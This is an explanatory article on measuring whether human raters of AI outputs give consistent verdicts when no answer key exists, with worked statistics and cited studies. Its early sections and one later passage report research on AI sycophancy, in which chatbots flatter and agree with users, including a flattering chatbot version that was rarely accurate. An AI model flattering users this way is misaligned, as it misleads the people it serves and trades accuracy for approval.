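# Test-retest reliability of human raters of AI outputs that have no verifiable answer

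## Checking human raters when no answer key exists

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. In AI development, the measurement is often a human rater's verdict on a system's output. Developers can check verdicts on arithmetic or code against a known answer, but they usually cannot do this for advice, summaries or judgements of harm. One proposed substitute is to show the rater the same item again some time later and see whether they give the same verdict.

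*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. It describes two possible replies to a person who tells a chatbot that they made somebody wait out of spite, one that encourages them and one that explains why the behaviour does harm. A rater who sees this pair has to choose the better reply.

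To mark that choice right or wrong, someone would need a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the replies, and no calculation supplies one. An investigator could follow the person for a year to see whether the friendship survived, but the person acted on only one of the two replies, and observers who agreed on everything that happened could still disagree about whether the year had gone well. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for cases where a model's approval was plainly misplaced. They used r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community whose members vote on whether the writer of a post behaved badly. Those votes are a sensible standard, but they are still other people's opinions.

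Raters can judge AI outputs with labels, scores or pairwise choices. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, distinguish judgements of kind from judgements of magnitude. Labelling a conversation as harassment or hate speech is a judgement of kind, while a score is a judgement of magnitude. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), for example, four raters scored simulated hearing consultations, and the AI scored higher than the human in 107 of the 115 pairs where the same rater scored both on the same case. A pairwise choice only orders two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed, and doesn't show how good either one is. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, notes that such relative judgements are quicker to make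 than scores, and that different raters tend to agree on them more.

Developers train models towards outputs that people have approved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues warned in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that this can pass users' liking for flattery on to the model. Evaluators use human verdicts to measure how often one model's outputs beat another's. They also use them to test automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs in place of people, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues describe in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025).

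### Why the key is missing

An answer key can be missing for different reasons, and what makes a good rater depends on the reason. The message about spite can illustrate all of them, because a small change in the question can turn one case into another.

Ask the rater which reply is more likely to lead to an apology, and the question has a correct answer that nobody can look up. A forecast of next year's court ruling is in the same position until the court rules, and so is a long proof that no mathematician has yet gone through. A good rater of such items is one whose verdicts match the truth, whether or not anyone ever learns it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this as a measurement model, in which rater *i* judges item *j* on occasion *t*:

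$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true answer, and $\beta_j$ is error from the item itself, such as an ambiguity that misleads every rater. The term $\rho_i$ is error from the rater's lasting tendencies, including gaps in expertise. The term $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error from temporary conditions, such as tiredness or distraction, and is the only one with a subscript for the occasion, $t$. For labels, the sum sets the probability of a correct verdict instead of the verdict itself. A good rater has a small $\rho_i$ and a small $\sigma_{ijt}$.

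Suppose a rater is asked whether a blunt critical reply or a gentler version of it is better advice. The blunt reply may be clearer and the gentle one easier to act on, so a sensible person could choose either. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one verdict is correct. Their examples are a reply whose helpfulness depends on how long an answer the reader wants, and a remark whose toxicity depends on the cultural setting. On such tasks, a good rater rejects the indefensible verdicts, and which defensible verdict they pick matters much less. Most rating forms allow only one choice, so they don't record when a rater would accept two. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a "response set", meaning every option the rater finds reasonable.

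One test compared two ways of choosing a judge of toxicity from five commercial language models. The judge chosen by the usual method, which reduces the human verdicts on each item to one official answer, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy.

Finally, when raters are asked which reply they would rather receive, the right answer may differ from one rater to the next. Chew and colleagues model this by giving each rater their own true value for an item, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's stable departure from it. One person may find "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time and another never, and neither is mistaken. For questions like this, a good rater reports their own view attentively and sincerely.

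Raters can make mistakes even when no answer key exists. Chew and colleagues imagine a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but misses it in "Whatever you say, boss", and so gives the wrong verdict by their own standards. To detect such errors, the researchers used a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, wrote down their reasons, and two months later reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it. This method assumes that the later judgment is the correct one, though raters can also be tired when they review.

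Instructions in real projects do not always make clear which of these questions the rater is answering. "Which response is better?" could mean any of them. Amidei warns that raters are prone to interpret broad criteria, such as overall quality, inconsistently. A rater who treats the question as a matter of fact on Monday and of taste on Thursday will look inconsistent for reasons that have little to do with skill.

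### What the usual checks can catch

Organisers of rating projects often mix in items whose answers they already know and count how many the rater gets right. This works well for arithmetic or geography. But somebody must have been able to settle the known-answer items, so they differ from the real ones in the respect that matters. Spotting that a chatbot has named the wrong capital city shows that a rater has some knowledge of capitals, but it doesn't show whether the same person can tell sound advice from soothing advice.

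Organisers can try to close the gap by writing keys for harder items, but those keys are matters of opinion. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined the official labels in a multilingual benchmark and found unadjudicated disagreements between the two annotators on roughly one prompt in ten. The pipeline kept the first annotator's label in nearly all of those cases. Before running any experiments for *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the first author reviewed 69 test cases and flagged 14 whose expected rating a reasonable second rater might have set differently. A rater who departs from the expected rating on one of those 14 may therefore have made a reasonable judgment rather than an error.

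Attention checks only catch people who click through without reading, for example by burying in the text an instruction to pick a particular option. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a similar check with a language model, which screened participants' messages for relevance in one study and their finished emails for relevance and effort in another. Nearly 400 people took part in the two studies, each talking to one of four versions of a chatbot. In a separate benchmark test, in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified chatbot and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

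None of those ratings was wrong in itself, because participants were discussing topics with no answer key, such as the four-day week, and rating their own satisfaction. But the result is a reason not to treat approval as a sign of accuracy, and screening for effort did not make the two match more closely.

Researchers rely most on inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different people give the same item the same verdict. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded the answers of a chatbot that helps students with policy questions. They were unanimous on whether an answer was grounded in its sources for 89.7% of the items, and the paper treats this as evidence that their consensus is "a stable reference" for testing an automated judge. "Stable" here means that the raters agreed with each other, not that each would give the same grade again. The inference is reasonable for this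 chatbot, because anyone who doubts a grade can check the policy document. Personal advice can't be checked that way, and people can agree about it because they share a taste or a blind spot.

Raters may agree with each other on labels that more experienced raters would question. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians and two medical students checked the labels in a dataset on battlefield medicine. The physicians each accepted 69% of the labels. The students accepted 93 to 94%, including 23 of the 30 that at least one physician had questioned. Someone who saw only the students' verdicts would have found near-perfect agreement and no sign of the physicians' doubts. The physicians marked labels "unclear" more often than "wrong", so the students were perhaps more overconfident than mistaken.

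The study of sycophancy supports the same conclusion for advice. In the two experiments that Cheng and colleagues reported in the preprint, participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality on average. This is weak evidence about hired raters, because each participant saw only one kind of reply, from the position of the person being flattered. A rater with no stake in the quarrel might be less influenced by flattery.

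Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters gave matching labels only 41 to 44% of the time, for a kappa of 0.17 (kappa is 0 when raters match no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always match). The paper concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against "a reference that does not exist". That seems right, but it leaves open whether the raters were bad. Two raters who disagree can both be right if the question has several correct answers or asks for a preference, but not if it has only one correct answer.

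Poor instructions sometimes cause inconsistent labels. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human raters disagreed on 23 of every 1,000 conversations when labelling hate speech and on 301 of every 1,000 when labelling non-violent crime. One cause of the broader problems with the human labels was that people put a conversation in a single neighbouring category, such as financial harm, instead of considering each category separately.

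### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability is whether one person produces the same data when coding the same documents again. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, is whether different people produce the same data when they work independently from the same instructions. Accuracy is how closely the codes match a trusted standard. For raters of AI outputs, repeated items test stability, inter-rater agreement tests reproducibility, and known-answer items test accuracy.

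Krippendorff ranks stability as weaker evidence than reproducibility or accuracy. Two raters who agree across a large set of items must each be fairly consistent, so a test of reproducibility detects inconsistency within each rater as well as differences between raters. A test of accuracy detects both, along with biases that all the raters share, but it requires a trusted standard. Because such standards are rarely available, he recommends measuring reproducibility. He attaches conditions, because raters who are close acquaintances, discuss the items or settle their doubts by consensus will produce agreement that is "deceptively higher".

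His recommendation suits the coding of newspapers, where the instructions are meant to make coders interchangeable. It suits AI outputs less well when several verdicts are defensible or the question asks for a preference, because a project may not want interchangeable raters. Stability is attractive in those cases because testing it requires neither a key nor a second rater, and an organiser can test it for every question one might ask about the message on spite. But it establishes less. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly consistent but always reads two degrees too high.

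The value of a rater's consistency depends on its intended use, and the most important use here is certification. Certifying a rater means deciding to accept that person's verdicts as evidence on items whose answers nobody can check. Besides measuring reliability, someone must choose a threshold and specify which items the certification covers.

Gates of this kind already exist for automated judges. In the procedure of *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), several experts first label the same responses independently, to test whether people can apply the written standards consistently. The judge must then reproduce the experts' adjudicated labels with an F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, above 0.70. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* includes a plan to require a measured level of agreement between humans before anyone scores a judge. Both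 gates depend on other people's verdicts. A gate based on self-agreement would instead use the rater's own earlier verdicts, measuring the share of repeated items on which the rater's two verdicts match.

Some researchers already collect the data that such a gate would need. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people evaluated AI-generated images, and each judged three items twice. Eight of the nine repeated verdicts matched, which the paper cites as a sign that the evaluators were generally self-consistent. With only nine repeats, one more or one fewer mismatch would have changed the agreement rate by eleven percentage points. But even if there had been nine hundred repeats and all had matched, what would that show about the raters?

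## How self-agreement is measured

Matching verdicts would show little if the items were so clear-cut that anyone would judge them the same way twice. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports how consistently one annotator marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, based on stock phrases that recurred weeks or months apart. The annotator's decisions on part of speech matched 99.3% of the time, and their decisions on which word depends on which matched every time. Stock phrases are easy to treat consistently, and the author calls these figures an upper bound for the documents as a whole.

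*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) used four labelling tasks, each with 50 texts that had divided earlier annotators. When the 16 participants labelled the texts again two weeks later, they gave the same label 74.2% of the time. To measure self-agreement on ordinary work, an organiser has to draw the repeated items from that work, preferably at random.

### Running the retest

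The organiser saves the exact outputs so that raters can judge the same ones again, because a chatbot asked the same question twice will often answer differently. The organiser then mixes the repeats into the rater's other work, without marking them or showing the first verdicts. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people which actions they would prefer from a robot in 1,800 scenarios, and each person judged 20 scenarios twice without being told.

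Shuffling keeps the repeats from appearing in a recognisable order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were, and each saw three of the pairs twice. At least 12 other items separated the two showings, and the session always began and ended with ordinary pairs. The researchers also swapped the left and right responses on the second showing.

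Swapping the order of the responses matters most when raters choose between them. A rater who always picks the response on the left has a self-agreement of 100% if the order stays the same and 0% if the organiser swaps it. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends swapping to expose this position bias in automated judges, and it works on people too. An organiser who swaps the order in only half the repeats can compare the two halves to see how much of a rater's apparent stability comes from position.

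The wait between the two ratings should be long enough for the rater to judge again instead of remembering the first rating. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days to judge stored pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, with their earlier choices hidden.

Finally, the organiser compares the verdicts, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. Those ten participants used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the researchers counted a match whenever the person preferred the same reply both times, however strongly. Of 75 repeats, 51 matched (68%). The similarity study counted only identical scores as matches. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeated scores matched (67%), and the other eight differed by at most one point. Allowing a one-point difference would have raised agreement to 100%, so it is safer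 to fix the rule before looking at the data.

### One rater, ten replies, two occasions

In this hypothetical example, a rater scores ten pieces of chatbot advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (excellent), then scores them again a month later.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

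Only replies 1 and 4 kept their scores, so the **percentage self-agreement** is 20%. That is low, even though no score moved by more than a point. The rater was mostly stricter the second time, and the average fell from 3.6 to 3.0.

The project may only need labels. If a score of 4 or 5 means "fit to send", the rater passed six replies the first time and four of those six the second time, so eight of the ten labels match, which is 80%. If a score of 1 means "harmful", the rater flagged reply 10 the first time and reply 9 the second time. Eight of the ten labels match again, but all eight are for replies that the rater never flagged. The rater didn't flag any reply both times, and identifying harmful replies is presumably what matters most.

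**Cohen's kappa** separates these two cases. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the rater had handed out the same number of each label at random on each occasion:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Researchers usually calculate kappa for two people, but it works equally well for one person on two occasions. For "fit to send", the rater said yes to 60% of replies and then to 40%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and kappa is $0.32/0.52 = 0.62$. For "harmful", $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, which is higher than the observed 0.80, so kappa is −0.11. If the rater flagged one reply out of a hundred on each occasion, again a different one each time, self-agreement would be 98% and kappa would still be slightly below zero.

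Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, measured one person's self-agreement with kappa because it corrects for chance. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment, then repeated the whole task twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Most lines in a myth don't begin a segment, so two readings would agree about most lines even if the boundaries were placed at random. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the reader had invented the labelling scheme. The study had only one reader, but it shows that a person can be fairly stable on one question and unstable on another about the same text. A project that asks several questions should therefore calculate self-agreement separately for each.

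Kappa is also unreliable when a label is rare, because it then depends on very few items. If the invented rater had flagged reply 10 again instead of reply 9, kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 1. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists label imbalance among the things that distort estimates of agreement and recommends reporting confidence intervals. Repeating more replies that are likely to be harmful would also help.

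On the full five-point scale, chance agreement in the example is 20%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Ordinary kappa treats near misses the same as large mismatches, while weighted kappa usually counts each mismatch according to the square of its size. The average squared gap between the two scores is 0.8 and chance would produce 3.4, so weighted kappa is $1 - 0.8/3.4 = 0.76$. It is higher than ordinary kappa because the rater's two scores are generally close even when they don't match.

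**The test-retest correlation** measures how closely the second scores follow a straight line when plotted against the first. Multiplying each reply's deviation from the first average by its deviation from the second, and adding up, gives 13. The sums of squared deviations are 16.4 and 14, so

$$r = \frac{13}{\sqrt{16.4 \times 14}} = 0.86$$

A uniform change in strictness does not affect the correlation. If a rater took exactly one point off every score in the second round, the correlation would be 1 and the exact agreement would be 0%.

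The correlation also depends on how varied the items are. If the organiser repeats only replies 1 to 6, which all scored 4 or 5 the first time, it drops to 0.73, though the rater has done nothing differently. In the 2025 project described in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two people scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Each person's second scores correlated only moderately with their own first scores, and less than the two people's second scores correlated with each other (0.678). The 250 texts included many on which the first scores had been far apart. Some of those first scores were probably mistakes, which the raters were unlikely to repeat.

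**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. To calculate it, the organiser splits the variation in the twenty scores into a part for the replies, a part for the occasions and a residual that neither can account for. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives three mean squares:

$$MS_{item} = \frac{28.2}{9} = 3.13 \qquad MS_{occ} = \frac{1.8}{1} = 1.80 \qquad MS_{res} = \frac{2.2}{9} = 0.24$$

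With two occasions and ten replies, the variances follow:

$$V_{item} = \frac{3.13 - 0.24}{2} = 1.44 \qquad V_{occ} = \frac{1.80 - 0.24}{10} = 0.16 \qquad V_{res} = 0.24$$

The consistency form of the ICC leaves out the change in the rater's average, and the absolute-agreement form includes it:

$$ICC_{cons} = \frac{V_{item}}{V_{item} + V_{res}} = 0.86 \qquad ICC_{abs} = \frac{V_{item}}{V_{item} + V_{occ} + V_{res}} = 0.78$$

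The right form depends on how the scores will be used. If a developer only wants to rank replies, consistency is enough, because a rater who becomes stricter by the same amount on every reply doesn't change the ranking. If a reply needs a score of at least 4 to be sent, the extra strictness matters, because it pushed replies 5 and 6 below 4.

### A model of repeated choice

When the rater simply picks response A or response B, a small model helps to interpret the percentage. Suppose the rater chooses A on item $i$ with probability $p_i$, and does so independently on each occasion. The two verdicts match if both are A, which has probability $p_i^2$, or if both are B, which has probability $(1-p_i)^2$. Adding these gives

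$$p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = 1 - 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

and averaging over the items gives the expected self-agreement, $a$:

$$a = 1 - 2E[p_i(1 - p_i)]$$

Expected self-agreement $a$ is 1 for a rater who always makes the same choice on a given comparison, so that every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and 0.5 for a rater who tosses a coin each time, so that every $p_i$ is 0.5. Under the model, it can't be lower than 0.5. A rater who scores well below that over many repeats must be doing something the model excludes, such as always picking the left-hand response when the retest swaps the order of the responses.

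Now suppose that the rater favours one response equally strongly on every item, and call the probability of choosing it $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* then corresponds to $p = 0.8$, since a rater who picks their favoured reply 80% of the time will match themselves 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). Self-agreement is lower than $p$ because either of the two verdicts can go against the rater's usual preference. The fit is only approximate because participants in that study could also answer "about the same" on their return, which would not have counted as a match.

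The model's assumption that all preferences are equally strong is also doubtful. When participants first called one reply "much better", they chose the same reply again in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Under the model, those rates correspond to favouring a reply about 85% and 71% of the time.

Very different raters can have the same self-agreement. A rater who chooses the favoured reply 80% of the time on every item has an expected self-agreement of 68%. So does a rater who always gives the same verdict on 36% of the items and chooses between the replies with equal probability on the rest. The second rater's consistent verdicts would be worth keeping if anyone could tell which they were.

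A third verdict per item would not distinguish these two raters by how often all their verdicts agree, because both would give three matching verdicts on 52% of items. With four verdicts per item, all four would match on 41% of items for one rater and 44% for the other, and an organiser would need a great many items to detect the difference.

### How uncertain one person's figure is

Suppose a rater matches on 15 of 20 repeats, which is 75%. A different 20 items, or the same 20 on another day, might have given 13 or 17. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. With observed share $\hat{a}$, $n$ repeats and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

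$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a rater gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeated items, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for their self-agreement runs from about 53% to 89%. On two-way choices, the rater could be very consistent or barely above the 50% expected from random answers. Almost any pass mark an organiser might choose falls within that range, so this result can't reliably show whether the rater meets it.

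Zhang and colleagues had 20 repeats per person and used each person's self-agreement to weight their data in the overall results. The interval doesn't apply exactly because participants could select several actions at once, but with so few repeats, some of the differences in weight must have come from chance.

Group averages are much more precise, because one person's lucky matches tend to cancel another's unlucky mismatches. If ten people each match on 15 of 20 repeats, and their underlying rates are similar, the interval for the group is about 69% to 80%, but each person's own interval is as wide as before.

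Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 annotators each repeat 200 labels. The group's average self-agreement had a standard error of only about one percentage point, but the individual figures were much less precise. They ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, and an annotator who scored exactly the average would have a Wilson interval of about 68% to 80%, nearly that whole range. The standard deviation between annotators was 4.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 3. So these annotators probably did differ in consistency, but not by much, and the data give little basis for ranking them.

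Estimating one person's self-agreement rate to within five percentage points either way would take nearly 300 repeats, leaving less time to judge new items. For pairwise choices, Amidei proposes a quicker check that needs no repeats. An organiser can look within a single session for circular preferences, where a rater prefers the first of three texts to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

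Raters can pass a check for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) by chance. When they compare three outputs in pairs and may not declare ties, random choices avoid a circle in six cases out of eight, and Amidei considers the check unsuitable for that format. The check also measures something slightly different from test-retest reliability, since a rater could have preferences without circles in March and the opposite preferences, also without circles, in April.

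### What a retest leaves mixed together

Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement theory that divides the variation in scores among its sources. When several raters score the same items on the same occasions, the total variance has seven parts:

$$V = V_I + V_R + V_O + V_{RI} + V_{RO} + V_{IO} + V_{RIO,e}$$

The letters stand for items, raters and occasions, and $e$ for whatever error is left.

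| Part | Example with scores for advice |
|---|---|
| $V_I$ | Some replies are better than others in the eyes of raters generally |
| $V_R$ | Some raters are stricter than others |
| $V_O$ | All the raters are stricter on one occasion |
| $V_{RI}$ | One rater has a lasting dislike of certain replies |
| $V_{RO}$ | One rater becomes stricter while the others don't |
| $V_{IO}$ | All the raters change their minds about one reply, perhaps after a news story |
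| $V_{RIO,e}$ | One rater changes their mind about one reply, or clicks the wrong button |

A retest of one rater can't separate all of these. In the invented data, the 1.44 for differences between replies combines $V_I$ with $V_{RI}$, so a rater's lasting prejudice against blunt advice adds to the intraclass correlation in the same way as a real difference in quality that everyone can see. The 0.16 for occasions combines $V_O$ with $V_{RO}$, so it could reflect a change in this rater or something that would have affected anybody. The residual of 0.24 combines $V_{IO}$ with $V_{RIO,e}$. A plain test-retest correlation separates even less, because it combines every difference between the occasions into one number, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out.

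Adding more raters to the same retest lets researchers estimate most of the parts separately. The last part still mixes real changes of mind about a single reply with slips, because each rater gives only one verdict per item on each occasion. Separating the two would require a second verdict on the same item within one occasion, but the rater could then easily remember the first.

Dividing the variance this way also helps with planning. Averaging the invented rater's two scores for each reply would halve the occasion and residual variance and raise the absolute-agreement ICC from 0.78 to 0.88. But the rater's lasting biases would remain in the average, and only adding other raters' scores can dilute them.

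Two occasions are also very few for estimating how much scores vary between occasions, since the 0.16 rests on a single difference between two averages. A rater who has become permanently stricter would produce the same scores as one who was in a bad mood on the second day, and the organiser would need at least a third occasion to tell them apart.

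## How often raters repeat their own verdicts

### Verdicts on AI outputs

People often change their minds within days, even about which answer they themselves would like to receive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% self-agreement in a study of whether users want a chatbot to draw on what it remembers about them. The 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with a profile of their circumstances and tastes. A language model answered each question twice, once with the relevant memories and once without, and the participant said which answer they would prefer.

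In the three-day retest, strong preferences lasted more often than weak ones (34 of 46 against 17 of 29), but chance could explain a gap of this size. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 60% to 84% for the strong preferences and 41% to 74% for the weak ones, and both are probably too narrow because all the verdicts came from the same ten people.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the weak preferences were too inconsistent to use. The main study had produced 673 preferences and 148 ties, and they kept only the 291 clear preferences to train and test a model that predicts users' choices. This made the data cleaner but excluded more than half the preferences, so the results don't show how well the model handles close calls.

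The model predicted 72.8% of those clear preferences correctly, which the paper describes as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. The model may have more room to improve than this suggests, because self-agreement compares two unreliable verdicts, while accuracy compares a prediction with only one. If participants had equally strong preferences on every pair, they chose their favoured reply about 85% of the time, so a perfect predictor would be right that often. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the others, a perfect predictor's limit would be 73.9%. The true limit is probably between the two, but the retest is too small to show where.

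For each participant, the retested pairs also came from 15 of 100 questions, which the researchers chose because the memories made their two answers differ most. Pairs of nearly identical answers would presumably produce more reversals. Participants had initially preferred one answer in every retested pair, so the study doesn't show how often people repeat a verdict of "about the same", which made up 18% of the verdicts in the main study.

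In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight raters scored how similar two responses were, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form (how the responses are written and laid out). Three people scored each pair, so one person's two scores can be compared with different people's scores. The study measures agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and count near misses as partial agreement.

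| Similarity judged | Same rater, identical score | Same rater, within one point | Different raters, within one point | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

The highest and lowest counts of identical scores differ by only three verdicts, too few to tell whether raters score meaning more consistently than overall similarity. The difference between one rater's repeated scores and the scores of different raters is more convincing. No rater's score changed by more than a point on repeat, while different raters were more than a point apart in roughly one comparison in five. The number of repeats is small, but the Wilson interval for 24 out of 24 repeats within a point still has a lower bound of 86%.

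The raters were also paying attention. When the researchers slipped in pairs of identical responses, 46 of the 48 scores were the maximum of 5, and the other two were 4s.

This is still weak evidence about how consistently people judge quality. Raters had to ignore which response was better, and it can be obvious that two texts are similar even when it's hard to tell whether either is good. Raters also did both rounds in one sitting. The rounds had about 41 items each and took about an hour in total, so raters saw a pair again minutes later and may have remembered their first score.

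### Labels on disputed texts

Abercrombie and colleagues left a longer gap and collected far more repeats, though on texts written by people instead of AI outputs. The four tasks are common in language research. Participants decided whether a message was offensive and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. For textual entailment, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For anaphora resolution, they decided whether an expression referred to anything, as "it" does in "it broke" but not in "it rained".

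| Task | Labels to choose from | Different raters agreed | Same rater agreed after two weeks | Kappa, same rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.17 |
| Textual entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.22 |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.23 |

The overall figure is almost the same as the 74.5% from an earlier study of hate-speech labels over a similar period. Earlier annotators had disagreed about the texts in this study, so self-agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. But only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task finished both rounds of all four tasks. They may have been more careful than those who left, which would have raised the figures.

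The paper averages its kappas across items, so they shouldn't be compared with a kappa for one rater across many items, such as the Sumerian scholar's.

Anaphora, a linguistic task, had the highest self-agreement, and sentiment, a social task, had the lowest. No other pair of tasks differed significantly in self-agreement. These results don't fit the researchers' expectation that the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, would be more subjective than the two linguistic ones. If they were, people would disagree with each other about what is offensive but stick to their own opinions.

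In every task, raters agreed with themselves more than with each other. The model of repeated choice from the previous section explains why this is the normal result. Suppose a rater gives an item the label $k$ with probability $p_k$, that this probability varies from rater to rater, and that all verdicts are independent. Then expected self-agreement, $a_{self}$, exceeds expected agreement between raters, $a_{inter}$, by the variance of those probabilities across raters, added up over the labels:

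$$a_{self} - a_{inter} = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

Suppose one rater calls a message offensive 90% of the time and another calls it offensive 10% of the time. Each matches their own earlier verdict 82% of the time, but they match each other only 18% of the time. If both are unsure and call it offensive half the time, both figures are 50%. The gap between how often raters match themselves and how often they match each other therefore measures lasting differences of opinion rather than shared uncertainty.

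By that measure, textual entailment had the most lasting disagreement, with a gap of 14 points, compared with four to six on the other three tasks. This is surprising because people usually think of entailment as a matter of logic and offence as a matter of personal values. Raters may have settled but different ideas about what "follows from" means, in which case a stricter definition in the instructions might bring them closer together. This is only a suggestion, since each task used just 50 hand-picked texts.

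### Sorting disagreements by their cause

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the same comparison on single items to tell texts that are matters of opinion from texts that are just unclear. They proposed a two-by-two table called the reliability-stability matrix, in which "reliability" means agreement between raters. Each percentage is the share of their 200 items that fell into that cell.

| | Different raters disagree | Different raters agree |
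|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their verdicts** | Subjective: people hold different but settled views (14.5%) | Straightforward: a clear item and good labels (40%) |
| **Raters change their verdicts** | Ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or a change in people's values (9%) |

Retesting raters is attractive for judgements with no answer key. If raters split evenly over a piece of blunt advice, retesting could help show whether they hold two different opinions or are guessing. A project could report both opinions if they are real, but it would do better to rewrite the question if raters are guessing.

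To test the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers in language technology labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They settled disagreements in discussion with a third. If the matrix worked, items labelled subjective should have had low agreement between raters but high self-agreement, and items labelled ambiguous should have had low agreement of both kinds. But the labels had no significant relation to the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26), and according to the paper, the experiment failed to validate the theory.

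The experiment doesn't refute the theory either, because its labels of which items were ambiguous were too unreliable to confirm even a good theory. Before their discussion, the two researchers agreed only weakly on these labels, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora.

The self-agreement figures for individual items were also imprecise. Sixteen people repeated their verdict on each item, and if twelve of them matched, the Wilson interval for that item's self-agreement runs from about 50% to 90%. Many items must therefore have been put in the wrong cell by chance. Sorting individual items this way would require many more raters per item, although averages over a whole task are much less affected by chance.

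Under the model above, an item's expected agreement between raters can't exceed its expected self-agreement, so few items should fall in the "systematic errors" cell unless something changes between the two occasions. The researchers make a similar point and mention that movements such as #MeToo might shift everybody's verdicts in one direction. But sampling error and the choice of where "high" begins on each scale could explain the 9% in their data without any such shift.

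### Professional judgement

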